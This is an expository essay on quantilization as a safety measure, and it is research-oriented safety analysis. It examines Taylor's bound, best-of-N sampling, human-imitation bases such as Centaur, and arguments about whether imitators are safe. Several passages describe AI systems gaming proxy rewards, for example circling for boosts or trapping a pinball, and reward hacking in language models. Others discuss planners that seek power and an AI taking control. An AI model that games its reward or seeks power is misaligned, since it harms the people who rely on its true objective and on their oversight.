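# Text-predicting language models and careful human behaviour as the base for quantilization

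## Quantilization and what it assumes about its base distribution

Quantilization is a proposed way to limit how hard an AI system pursues its goal. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions that its designers already trust, such as the actions people would take in the same position, and picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent. A maximizer would instead look for the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, introduced quantilization in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a workshop at the AAAI conference in early 2016.

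A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution and keeps a fraction q of it. Taylor proved that a quantilizer does, on average, at most 1/q times as much unforeseen harm as its base. Because this guarantee is relative to the base, it provides a lot of assurance if the base is people doing a familiar job with care, and very little if the base is itself dangerous. Most questions about the safety of a quantilizer are therefore questions about its base.

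### Why maximizing a proxy goes wrong

Designers seldom manage to write down everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy utility, a score that covers most, but not all, of what they want. An action's hidden cost is the harm it does that the proxy does not count. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, whose score does not account for whether it crashes the market in the process.

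Real systems have behaved in similar but milder ways. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximized its score by travelling in a small circle to hit a single boost, without finishing the race. Simulated walkers maximized their speed by growing large legs and falling over.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it with a "proxy gap", the true value of an output minus its proxy score. On ordinary outputs, a high score goes with real quality. Optimization then moves the system towards unusual outputs, where superficial features dominate the score and it no longer tracks quality.

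*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A generator has three outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives weight 0.6 to true acceptability and 0.4 to an irrelevant feature on which the rare output scores very high, so the proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who checked this proxy on typical samples would find it informative, because the better of the two common outputs also scores higher and the rare one hardly ever appears. But a maximizer always picks the rare output, even though it is the least acceptable of the three.

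### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer chooses from a set of actions using a base distribution D over them, a proxy utility U, and a number q above 0 and no greater than 1. It ranks the actions by U and keeps them, from the best down, until their total probability under D reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. It then draws one action at random in proportion to the probability kept, so each action kept in full is 1/q times as likely as it was under D.

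The parameter q is a fraction of the base distribution's probability, not of the number of possible actions. A thousand strange plans, each of which people would choose once in a billion tries, together have one millionth of the base's probability. However well these plans score, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses one of them with a probability of at most one in ten thousand.

At q = 1 the agent copies the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer over the actions the base sometimes takes. One way to build a quantilizer is to set a threshold score and draw from the base until a draw reaches it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure for language models under the name "rewind-and-repeat". The distribution it derives is a quantilizer's, with q equal to the chance that a single draw reaches the threshold,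 and the procedure takes 1/q draws on average.

On the three outputs above, quantilizers of different strength do as follows:

| Agent | Chance of the rare bad output | Average true acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base (q = 1) | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| q = 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

So mild selection helps, but stronger selection loses part of the gain and then does worse than no selection. The average proxy score rises at every step, so nobody watching only that score would notice the decline. Language models behave much like this in experiments. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for several common selection methods, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. In its experiments, true reward rises and then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. The paper also gives a method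 for finding the peak, but calibrating it requires samples of the true reward, which nobody has for a hidden cost.

### The bound and why no other agent beats it

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and c(a) for the hidden cost of a, which is zero or more. By construction Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

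The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected hidden cost. The derivation doesn't depend on what the hidden cost is or which actions incur it, so the result holds even for harms that nobody thought of.

Suppose that people doing some job cause a disaster once in a million tries, and that q is 0.01. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most 100 times as often, or once in ten thousand tries. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the quantilizer causes them as often as people do. Designers cannot tell in advance which case holds, so they have to plan for the worse one.

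The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision. Over 10,000 decisions at the worst-case rate, the quantilizer in this example causes one disaster in expectation, compared with 0.01 if people made the decisions. The ratio is still 100 because the harms add up. If the harm comes from a combination of decisions, the ratios multiply, so two decisions at q = 0.01 can make a harmful pair 10,000 times as likely as under the base. For example, an agent might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base, while another computer records the choices as bits and later runs them as a program. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the coin flip, but a long enough series of trades could encode any program. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly.

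Taylor also proved that no other agent gets more proxy utility with the same protection. If an agent takes some action with more than 1/q times its base probability, and that action carries all of the hidden cost, then the agent's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base's. To keep the guarantee against every possible hidden cost, an agent must therefore take each action a with probability at most D(a)/q. It gets the most proxy utility under that cap by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The result is a q-quantilizer.

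An agent that ever does something its base never does therefore has no such guarantee. Carey points out that this applies to a common family of methods, those that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of a reward score and an imitation score. When there are very many possible actions, the base assigns almost no probability to any one of them, so an agent that settles on a single action can incur an unlimited hidden loss.

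### Hidden benefits

In Taylor's setting the hidden term is always a cost, but Carey allows it to be a benefit too. In Carey's setting, an action's true value is its proxy utility plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The only assumption about the base distribution is that its hidden reward averages at least −k.

If the hidden reward can never exceed some ceiling c, quantilizers still have the best guarantee available. A q-quantilizer's true value is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q minus c(1−q)/q. When c is zero, this is Taylor's bound. But the last term can be large. Suppose q is 0.01, and 99% of what people do carries a hidden benefit of 1 while the other 1% carries a hidden harm of 99. The benefits and harms cancel, so people look harmless on average. If the proxy ranks the harmful 1% at the top, the quantilizer takes only those actions and loses 99 every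 time.

Without a ceiling, the loss in this example can be arbitrarily large. No quantilizer with q below 1 then has any guarantee, and only plain imitation keeps one, because it preserves the benefits along with the harms. In the reverse case, hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits do not. Maximizing the proxy then has a guarantee, since it can lose no more than the limit, and so does imitation. Quantilizing adds no further guarantee, because every action it keeps might carry the full loss, and all the benefits that made the base look acceptable might be among the actions it discards.

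The ceiling seems most plausible for narrow tasks with short-lived effects, where a person can do only a modest amount of good beyond what the score records. Careful work, however, has many benefits that no score measures. A nurse who rechecks a chart may prevent an overdose, but a score based on patients seen per hour would rank that shift low. Selecting on the proxy can therefore remove the habits that made the people safe. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey, who also tried the method on three games, concludes that the theory gives useful guarantees only when there is such a ceiling, though the method may help more widely in practice.

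### KL divergence and best-of-N

Language model researchers usually measure the distance between an agent and its base with the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the base's, averaged over the agent's own choices. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if the agent sometimes does what the base never does.

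A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), because every action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, apart from a possible partial action at the boundary. This bound is 0.7 nats at q = 0.5 and 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of optimizing proxies, uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization someone has applied, and gives the same formula for sampling from a subset of the base distribution.

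The converse does not hold, because KL divergence is an average of log ratios, while Taylor's bound needs a cap on the largest ratio. In the earlier example, people cause a disaster once in a million tries. An agent that causes it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly as people do has a KL divergence from them of only about 1.06 nats. The 0.01-quantilizer can diverge from people by up to 4.6 nats, yet it causes the disaster at most 0.01% of the time. An agent constrained only by that 4.6-nat limit could cause it about 38% of the time. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near a reference model, but a small KL divergence does not by itself imply anything like Taylor's guarantee.

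Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one, is much closer to quantilization. An output can be selected only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. The ratio of its best-of-N probability to its base probability therefore never exceeds N, and expected hidden cost is at most N times the base's, just as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Beirami and colleagues derive an exact formula for best-of-N probabilities that gives the same cap. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also gives it through a more general result, which bounds a family of divergences whose most extreme member is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

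However, best-of-N has no sharp cut-off. With N = 100, there is a 37% chance that no draw lands in the top 1% of the base, in which case the selected output comes from below that level. Which method does better depends on what is held fixed. Beirami and colleagues find that, for a given KL divergence, best-of-N beats a fresh draw from the base more often than sampling above a threshold does. But if the largest ratio to the base probability is fixed at 100, the threshold method wins 99.5% of the time and best-of-100 at most 99.0%. The largest ratio is the relevant measure for hidden costs.

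Beirami and colleagues showed that ln N − (N−1)/N, which many papers had used as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large N is. The formula is still fairly accurate when every output is improbable. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-N would need an N of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence. At that N, best-of-N could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 6%.

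The cap also doesn't ensure that best-of-N makes good choices. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes best-of-N's weakness to reward models that are accurate only on typical samples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. It finds that as N grows, best-of-N increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too optimistic. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, which resembles quantilizing, helped only modestly in that study.

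### What careful people bring to the argument

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, even if one cannot vouch for any particular apple. It then asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. It also warns that selecting more strongly will seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

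If the base is people acting carefully in the task, these questions have reasonable answers. Disasters are rare because the people doing the job see trouble coming and avoid it. The bound depends entirely on that rarity. If they caused a disaster once in a thousand tries rather than once in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer's bound on the chance of disaster would be one in ten.

We can also learn people's disaster rate from experience, but being 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tries without a disaster. Some long-established jobs have records on that scale, but most other jobs do not. Even a good record is evidence only about situations like the ones in it.

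The least obvious contribution of a human base is that its actions are attempts at the task. A person at a trading desk produces trades, and the top 1% of those by expected profit are mostly good trades. If the base were so broad that only one draw in 10,000 was an attempt at the job, selecting the best 1% of attempts would require a q of one in a million. The quantilizer could then multiply the base's hidden harm by a million, including the harm from any draw that had nothing to do with the job but happened to score well.

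A human base also keeps out strategies that no sensible person would try. MIRI gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. This might score very well, but people almost never do it, so a quantilizer almost never does either. The same goes for handing the job over to a maximizer. The drawback is that brilliant, harmless ideas that people almost never have stay almost as rare, and if people nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, the quantilizer has hardly anything to select from. Anyone who wants more from the system therefore has a reason to lower q or look for a wider base.

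### What a text model is trained to do

Nobody has recordings of careful people doing every task one might want done, but AI developers do have pretrained text models. To make one, developers collect a very large body of documents, including web pages, books and computer code, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a neural network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that did come next by adjusting the network to lower the average negative logarithm of that probability. To produce text, one draws a token according to the network's predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Turning the model into a helpful assistant takes further training.

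A text-predicting language model is a convenient base for quantilization. Sampling from it takes little compute, best-of-N works on it without modification, and people wrote most of its training documents. But its probabilities describe how a document is likely to continue. They reflect every sort of author, and many documents describe actions that their authors never took or would never take. The training objective has no term for harm or for whether an output is a sensible attempt at anybody's task.

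Training loss also barely penalizes the errors that matter most here. Suppose a model predicts a careful person's choices perfectly, except that 1% of the time it produces something disastrous that the person would never do. Its loss on the person's choices is worse than a perfect predictor's by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per choice. The model is a very good predictor, but it is useless as the base for a 0.01-quantilizer, because if the disastrous outputs score highest, they fill the entire top 1%. Real models need not err in this way, but a low training loss is weak evidence that they don't.

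Taylor's inequality holds for any base distribution, including a text model. The open questions are what hidden cost the factor 1/q multiplies when a document predictor replaces careful people as the base, and whether anyone has good reason to think that cost is small.

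## A base learned from people acting in the task

The most direct way to get the base Taylor had in mind is to record people (the demonstrators) doing the task and train a model (the imitator) to imitate them. Every recorded action is an attempt at the task, which is not true of the documents a language model is trained on. But a quantilizer built this way draws its actions from the imitator, so the factor 1/q multiplies the imitator's hidden cost, which may be larger than the demonstrators'.

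### Quantilizing recorded play

In 2019, Carey ran a small test of this idea using three games from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of environments for reinforcement learning. In each game, the agents received a proxy reward that can diverge from the true score.

| Game | Recorded human games | Proxy reward | True score | What the proxy maximizer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Speed in reaching the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
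| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey played the Mountain Car games and split the Hopper games with a student volunteer, over about four hours. (The two players' Hopper counts add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total.) The pinball games came from a public collection of human Atari play.

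To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole games by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on those games to predict the player's next action from the current state of the game (behavioural cloning). The advantage of ranking whole games is that the factor 1/q applies once per game instead of multiplying from move to move. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the paper's description of its methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. For comparison, Carey also trained an imitator on the full set of games and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy.

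The quantilizers beat the maximizer on true score in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

This is roughly the reverse of what the theory suggests. Of the three games, Taylor's guarantee applies only to pinball, because the hidden term there can never raise the true reward. Hopper has no such guarantee, but the human players' games with more forward lean also tended to show better performance. In pinball, even the proxy showed no clear trend as q fell, so selecting better games to learn from did not reliably produce an agent that scored better.

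Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out. The first is that the quantilizer has only a finite sample from the base. With q = 0.01, the top 1% is about nine games of Mountain Car, 38 of Hopper and four of pinball. Four games is very little data for training a network, and some of the best pinball scores are probably luck. Lowering q therefore makes the selection stronger but also makes the imitator worse. A sample this small also contains no information about disasters that happen once in a million games.

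The second source of error is that the network only approximates the selected games. If a clone makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, it makes at least one mistake in 63% of 100-move games, and after a mistake it may be in a position that no demonstrator was ever in. A clone can also take actions that no demonstrator could. In Hopper, the players used keys that applied a force of −1, 0 or +1 at each of three joints, which gave them 27 possible actions, but the cloned agents applied the average of the predicted forces. An average of 0.3 has zero probability under the human base, so the guarantee strictly does not cover it. This is probably harmless in Hopper, but if a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, averaging the two actions would steer the car into the obstacle.

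### Centaur

Carey's networks for Mountain Car and Hopper had two layers of 20 units and learned everything from the recorded games. A pretrained text model starts the same job with much more knowledge. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-101, contains plain-English transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 participants made 10.7 million choices. Participants choose between slot machines, remember letters, or predict the weather from tarot cards, and the transcript marks each key they press.

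Centaur differs from an ordinary text model in its training objective. Binz and colleagues counted prediction error only on the tokens that record a participant's response, so training did not reward the model for completing instructions or descriptions. They trained small added components with 0.15% of the model's parameters and left Llama's original parameters unchanged. One pass through the data was enough, and *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports in its methods section that longer training led to overfitting.

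For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and held out the other 10%. The average negative log-likelihood of the held-out choices was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning, and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur therefore gave the choices people made a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. It predicted choices better than the specialist models in all but one experiment. It also predicted them better than Llama when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third slot machine, or tested it on logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data.

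As a base for quantilization, a model trained on Psych-101 is much closer to Taylor's argument than a web-text model is. Its main limitation is that the data come from experiments in which participants pressed keys for points and couldn't cause serious harm, such as crashing a market or overdosing a patient. Psych-101 therefore contains almost no evidence about how careful people avoid disasters, although it has a lot about how people choose.

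### Predicting people and acting like them

In the held-out test, the model predicts one choice at a time and always sees what the real participant did before. A quantilizer acts, so its history consists of its own earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple case to show that a model can do well in the first setting and badly in the second. One of two slot machines pays out more often, and halfway through the experiment the odds switch. A model that mostly repeats the participant's last choice predicts well, because it errs mainly around the switch. When it runs on its own choices, it tends to stay with the first machine and never adapts.

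Centaur showed a milder version of this. In a task with one such switch, it had better predictive scores than Llama but adapted less when it ran on its own choices, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not from people. Namazova and colleagues also ran Centaur on the Horizon task, in which people explore two slot machines more when they have more choices left, and found that it did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like results on the same task, with an average reward of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, and a similar level of exploration. The two reports used different statistics, and different patterns of choices can earn a similar average reward. The problem is probably worse for a quantilizer than in either test, because selecting high-scoring actions at every step leads to histories that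 few participants had.

Another criticism is that Centaur may not rely on the task instructions. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) took four tasks on which Centaur did especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to output the character J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted human choices very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two when everything except the sequence of choices was removed. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding said that a test can miss overfitting if the training and test data contain the same shortcuts.

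Liu and Ding found that Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, which suggests that it doesn't ignore them, and they do not conclude that the general approach is invalid. But an imitator that relies largely on patterns in past choices may not change its behaviour when told that the red button is live today, as careful people would.

Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. This matters less for quantilization than for psychology, because Taylor's bound depends only on the probabilities of actions. It still matters when the system meets a new situation, where a match with past behaviour gives little reason to expect a match with future behaviour.

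Some evidence also favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop theories of how people choose between products, using only Centaur's simulated choices as data. On ten experiments with real people, the two resulting theories had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories the agents started from. Theories developed on human data reached 0.018. Jagadish and colleagues argue that this works because a simulator used to compare theories only has to be right about the patterns on which they disagree. They expect accuracy to matter more as experiments move away from Centaur's training data. Quantilization is a much more demanding use, because it depends on the probability of actions that hardly appear in the data.

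### Why a good average match is not enough

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is one of several benchmarks that measure how closely a language model's distribution over answers matches the human one. It combines 20 datasets of moral dilemmas, economic choices, surveys and similar questions. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every answer the same probability. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Centaur, to which most of the questions were new, scored 8.5, about half the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama.

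Newer models do better on many tasks, but even a high score would not show that a model is a safe base for quantilization. Suppose people choose among four options with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 20% and one in a million, and the last option is a disaster. An imitator gives the disaster 1% and scales the other three down slightly. This imitator scores 96.7 on the formula that Hu and colleagues use. Yet if the disaster has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of this base will always choose it.

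Let ε be the total variation distance between the imitator and the people, which is the largest difference between their probabilities of taking an action in any given set. If people cause a disaster with probability p, the imitator causes it with probability at most p + ε, and the quantilizer with probability at most (p + ε)/q. If p is one in a million, this bound stays within twice the original guarantee of p/q only if ε is also at most one in a million.

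An imitator that moves a millionth of its probability from human actions to non-human ones raises its average loss by about a millionth of a nat, which is far too little for an average over test data to detect. Binz and colleagues had 992,867 held-out responses, and their reported effect sizes imply that the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats across responses. The standard error of the average is then about 0.0007 nats, or 700 times the increase in loss.

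The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for leaving out something people do, but it barely penalises adding something people never do, and safety under quantilization depends mostly on avoiding that second error. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models that return a choice directly, without writing any text. One of them rounded its probabilities to four decimals and so gave zero to 192 of 108,248 human responses in one task, which made its loss infinite.

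Centaur may already make errors of this second kind. According to Science (2025), critics complain that it recalls too many digits in memory tests and reacts faster than any human could. These errors are harmless in themselves, but if the proxy utility were the number of digits recalled, the top 1% of the base might be mostly answers that no participant could have given.

The better-known error in language models is that their answers vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a model that reproduced the numbers people most often choose, 33, 50 and 66, but gave less common ones far too rarely. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) finds that models reduce human variety to a few simplified types. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro,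 and found the same tendency in general-purpose models, even where they predicted the average answer better. Models trained on behavioural data kept more variety but often did worse at predicting individuals.

Too little spread mainly makes a quantilizer less useful, because it has fewer actions to choose from. It does not make the base safe, since a model can omit most unusual human actions and still give a little probability to actions no person would take. Adding spread helps only if it matches the variety in what people do. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text model into an assistant, improves the match with people's answers on questions where they agree and worsens it where they disagree most. A developer who wants human variety therefore has some reason to start from a model without that training, but its wider spread may include more unusual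 human actions and more actions no person would take.

A more promising check is to sample from the quantilizer itself and have people inspect the results. If they find no disaster in 30,000 draws, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten thousand. Showing with the same confidence that the base's rate is below one in a million takes a hundred times as many draws. The check works only for harms that the inspectors can recognize, in situations like the ones they tested.

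### Human variety and the learner's ignorance

A better learner would reduce these errors but raise a different problem, which a reader described to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in the comments on issue 48 of his Alignment Newsletter. That issue had summarized the work on quantilization. The reader suggested that if machine learning predicts a person very well, it will predict with near certainty that the person does one particular thing, and that if it predicts less well, any remaining spread in its predictions reflects the learning algorithm more than the person.

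An imitator's prediction can be uncertain because the person acts differently at different times in the same situation, or because the person is consistent but the imitator lacks the data to tell which action they will take. Before seeing the person act, the imitator might give left and right 50% each in both cases. If the person tosses a coin every time, 50% is still the right prediction after ten lefts in a row. If the person always turns the same way and the imitator just didn't know which, one observation is enough to tell.

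A quantilizer samples from an imitator's predictions without distinguishing variation in the person's behaviour from the imitator's uncertainty about that behaviour. Suppose the top 1% of the imitator's distribution consists entirely of actions other than a careful person's usual ones. If the person really takes those actions 1% of the time, their safety record includes the results, and Taylor's argument applies. If the 1% comes from the imitator's uncertainty, the person may never take any of those actions, and a lifetime of safe work is no evidence about what they would cause. Stronger selection makes the agent rely more on this uncertain part of the prediction, and even an ideal Bayesian learner can have some of this uncertainty.

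Comparing two models can measure part of the ignorance. When one model predicts the same choices better than another from the same information, the difference in loss is due to the weaker model's ignorance, because the people are the same. Llama's loss on Psych-101 was 0.58 nats and Centaur's was 0.44, so at least 0.14 nats of Llama's loss was ignorance. It is harder to tell how much of Centaur's loss is also ignorance, because nobody knows how predictable the participants are.

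Hou's results suggest that the answer depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, people chose between two options described by several attributes. Minitaur, the small version of Centaur, had a loss of 0.72, slightly worse than a coin flip, while a general-purpose Claude model reached 0.21. Most of Minitaur's uncertainty therefore came from the model's own limitations, not from variation in people's choices. On the Horizon task, Minitaur, the Claude model and a fitted psychological model all had losses between 0.39 and 0.41. People's choices in that task may be that variable, but all three models could also fail to capture the same pattern.

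Current models are far from predicting individuals with near certainty. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model trained to predict a person's withheld answers from their other answers or writing. Its accuracy averaged 50.4% over 29 domains, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for frontier language models. Existing imitators therefore fit the reader's second case, and the first, a predictor with no spread left, is a concern for the future.

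One partial answer is to imitate a group. If the imitator doesn't know which trader is at the desk, even an excellent prediction has the spread of all the traders, which reflects real differences in how they trade. But the quantilizer then selects among people as well as among actions. If one trader in 200 is reckless and the reckless trades have the highest expected profits, a 0.01-quantilizer makes a reckless trade half the time. Taylor's bound accounts for this, because the base's expected harm includes the reckless trader's. Everyone in the group therefore has to be careful, including the members whose actions score highest on the proxy.

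### Varying the starting conditions

Shah had no great answer but suggested an idea based on the observation that people often don't follow a plan because it never came to mind, not because they judged it bad. Designers could ask an excellent predictor what a person would do under many slightly different starting conditions, and use the resulting distribution of actions as the base. The conditions could differ in the order of a list of options, the temperature of the room, or some random words the person had just thought of. Shah acknowledged that changing the temperature would worsen a decision about whether to wear a jacket, but expected the method to be fine in most cases, especially if designers vary different things in different domains.

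The idea repairs the logic of the argument. If the predictor is perfect, every action in the new base is one the person would take in some nearby condition, so none of the spread comes from the predictor's uncertainty. The bound then holds with the person's average harm across those conditions in place of their harm under ordinary conditions. The two are about equal if careful people stay careful when conditions change slightly, such as when the room is a little warmer.

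However, the quantilizer now searches over conditions too. Suppose that one in a thousand sets of random words makes the person think of a reckless plan that they fail to think through, and that this plan has the highest proxy score. The quantilizer follows that plan 10% of the time with q = 0.01 and every time with q = 0.001. Designers would have to keep the fraction of conditions that lead to reckless plans far below q, and to know that fraction even though most of the conditions never occurred. The safest variations probably affect which acceptable plan occurs to someone without affecting their judgement, but these may add little in jobs where training and checklists make good workers do the same thing every time.

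With an imperfect predictor, the variations can reintroduce the learner's own habits. In one task from Hou's benchmark, people uncover information before a route is chosen. Uncovering information was free in the version where the models acted on their own, but four models, including Minitaur, stopped at once in all 23,750 episodes. The option to stop was always listed first, and Hou suspects that the models partly favoured the first position. If so, reordering the list would make their choices vary a lot, but much of that variation would reveal nothing about people. Human choices can also depend on order, so the only way to tell whether the variation resembles people's is to run the reordered task with people and compare.

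Demonstrators could make themselves unpredictable on purpose by writing down several plans they would be willing to carry out and letting dice decide. Even an excellent imitator can't learn to predict the dice, so it keeps this spread of plans, and a careful person has considered each one. This method takes up the demonstrators' time and limits selection. With 20 equally likely plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 already picks the best one. At lower values of q, it gains only from actions that were not on the list, and if the demonstrators always keep to their lists, every such action comes from the imitator's errors.

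## A text predictor used as an actor, without any selection

A quantilizer with q = 1 samples directly from its base, so the factor of 1/q does not increase the base's expected harm. A natural first test of a text model is therefore whether sampling actions from it is about as safe as letting a person act.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider some kinds of advanced AI an extinction risk, but they argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators of humans probably are not. Their main argument is that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell from one. Training pushes an imitator towards a safe target, which is behaviour that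 nobody can distinguish from a human's.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Their argument also doesn't cover agents optimized for reward while being kept close to an imitator. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method is unreliable.

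The argument is fairly convincing about extinction for plain imitation, but history only shows what people did with the abilities they had. Some would probably have taken far more power if they could have. A good imitator has human limits as well as human motives, and the limits may account for much of its safety. Running it at a thousand times human speed, or in a million copies, would loosen those limits.

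The argument also depends on how extreme the outcome is. People do commit fraud and give overdoses, so an imitator that did these things somewhat too often would be hard to tell from a person. Cohen and Hutter write about extinction, but Taylor's bound covers every hidden cost, including ordinary harms, and for those one needs to know the imitator's actual error rate.

### Simple planners and dangerous stories

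Two of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer apply directly to a text model that simply acts. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the process behind them, including the planning, but probably won't learn exactly the right process. People plan over a limited period and want limited amounts of things. The model might learn a version of planning without those limits, which could be simpler to describe, and such a planner might seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, and noted that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless.

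Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator capable of taking over the world should also be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. It has to explain all of its training data, and "people act like people, except in situations A, B and C, where they act optimally" is a cumbersome explanation. A dataset of only optimal actions would not require these exceptions, but people can't recognize optimal actions well enough to assemble one. Nor has anyone ever acted optimally in the relevant sense, which would mean taking over the world just to make sure that a plan succeeds. Even agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper is very different from that.

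Data can quickly outweigh simplicity. As a rough calculation, suppose an imitator weights each hypothesis by its simplicity and by how well it predicts the data, and that the unlimited planner takes 200 fewer bits to describe than the human-like one. The unlimited planner starts with 2²⁰⁰ times the weight. But its relative weight halves whenever it gives a recorded action half the probability that the human-like hypothesis does, so 200 such actions cancel the advantage. A large record of human behaviour should contain far more than 200 of them.

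Neural networks don't weigh hypotheses this neatly. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to correct an error like this, because a small change to the model would improve its predictions. That is a good reason to trust a well-trained imitator, but less reassuring about one halfway through training.

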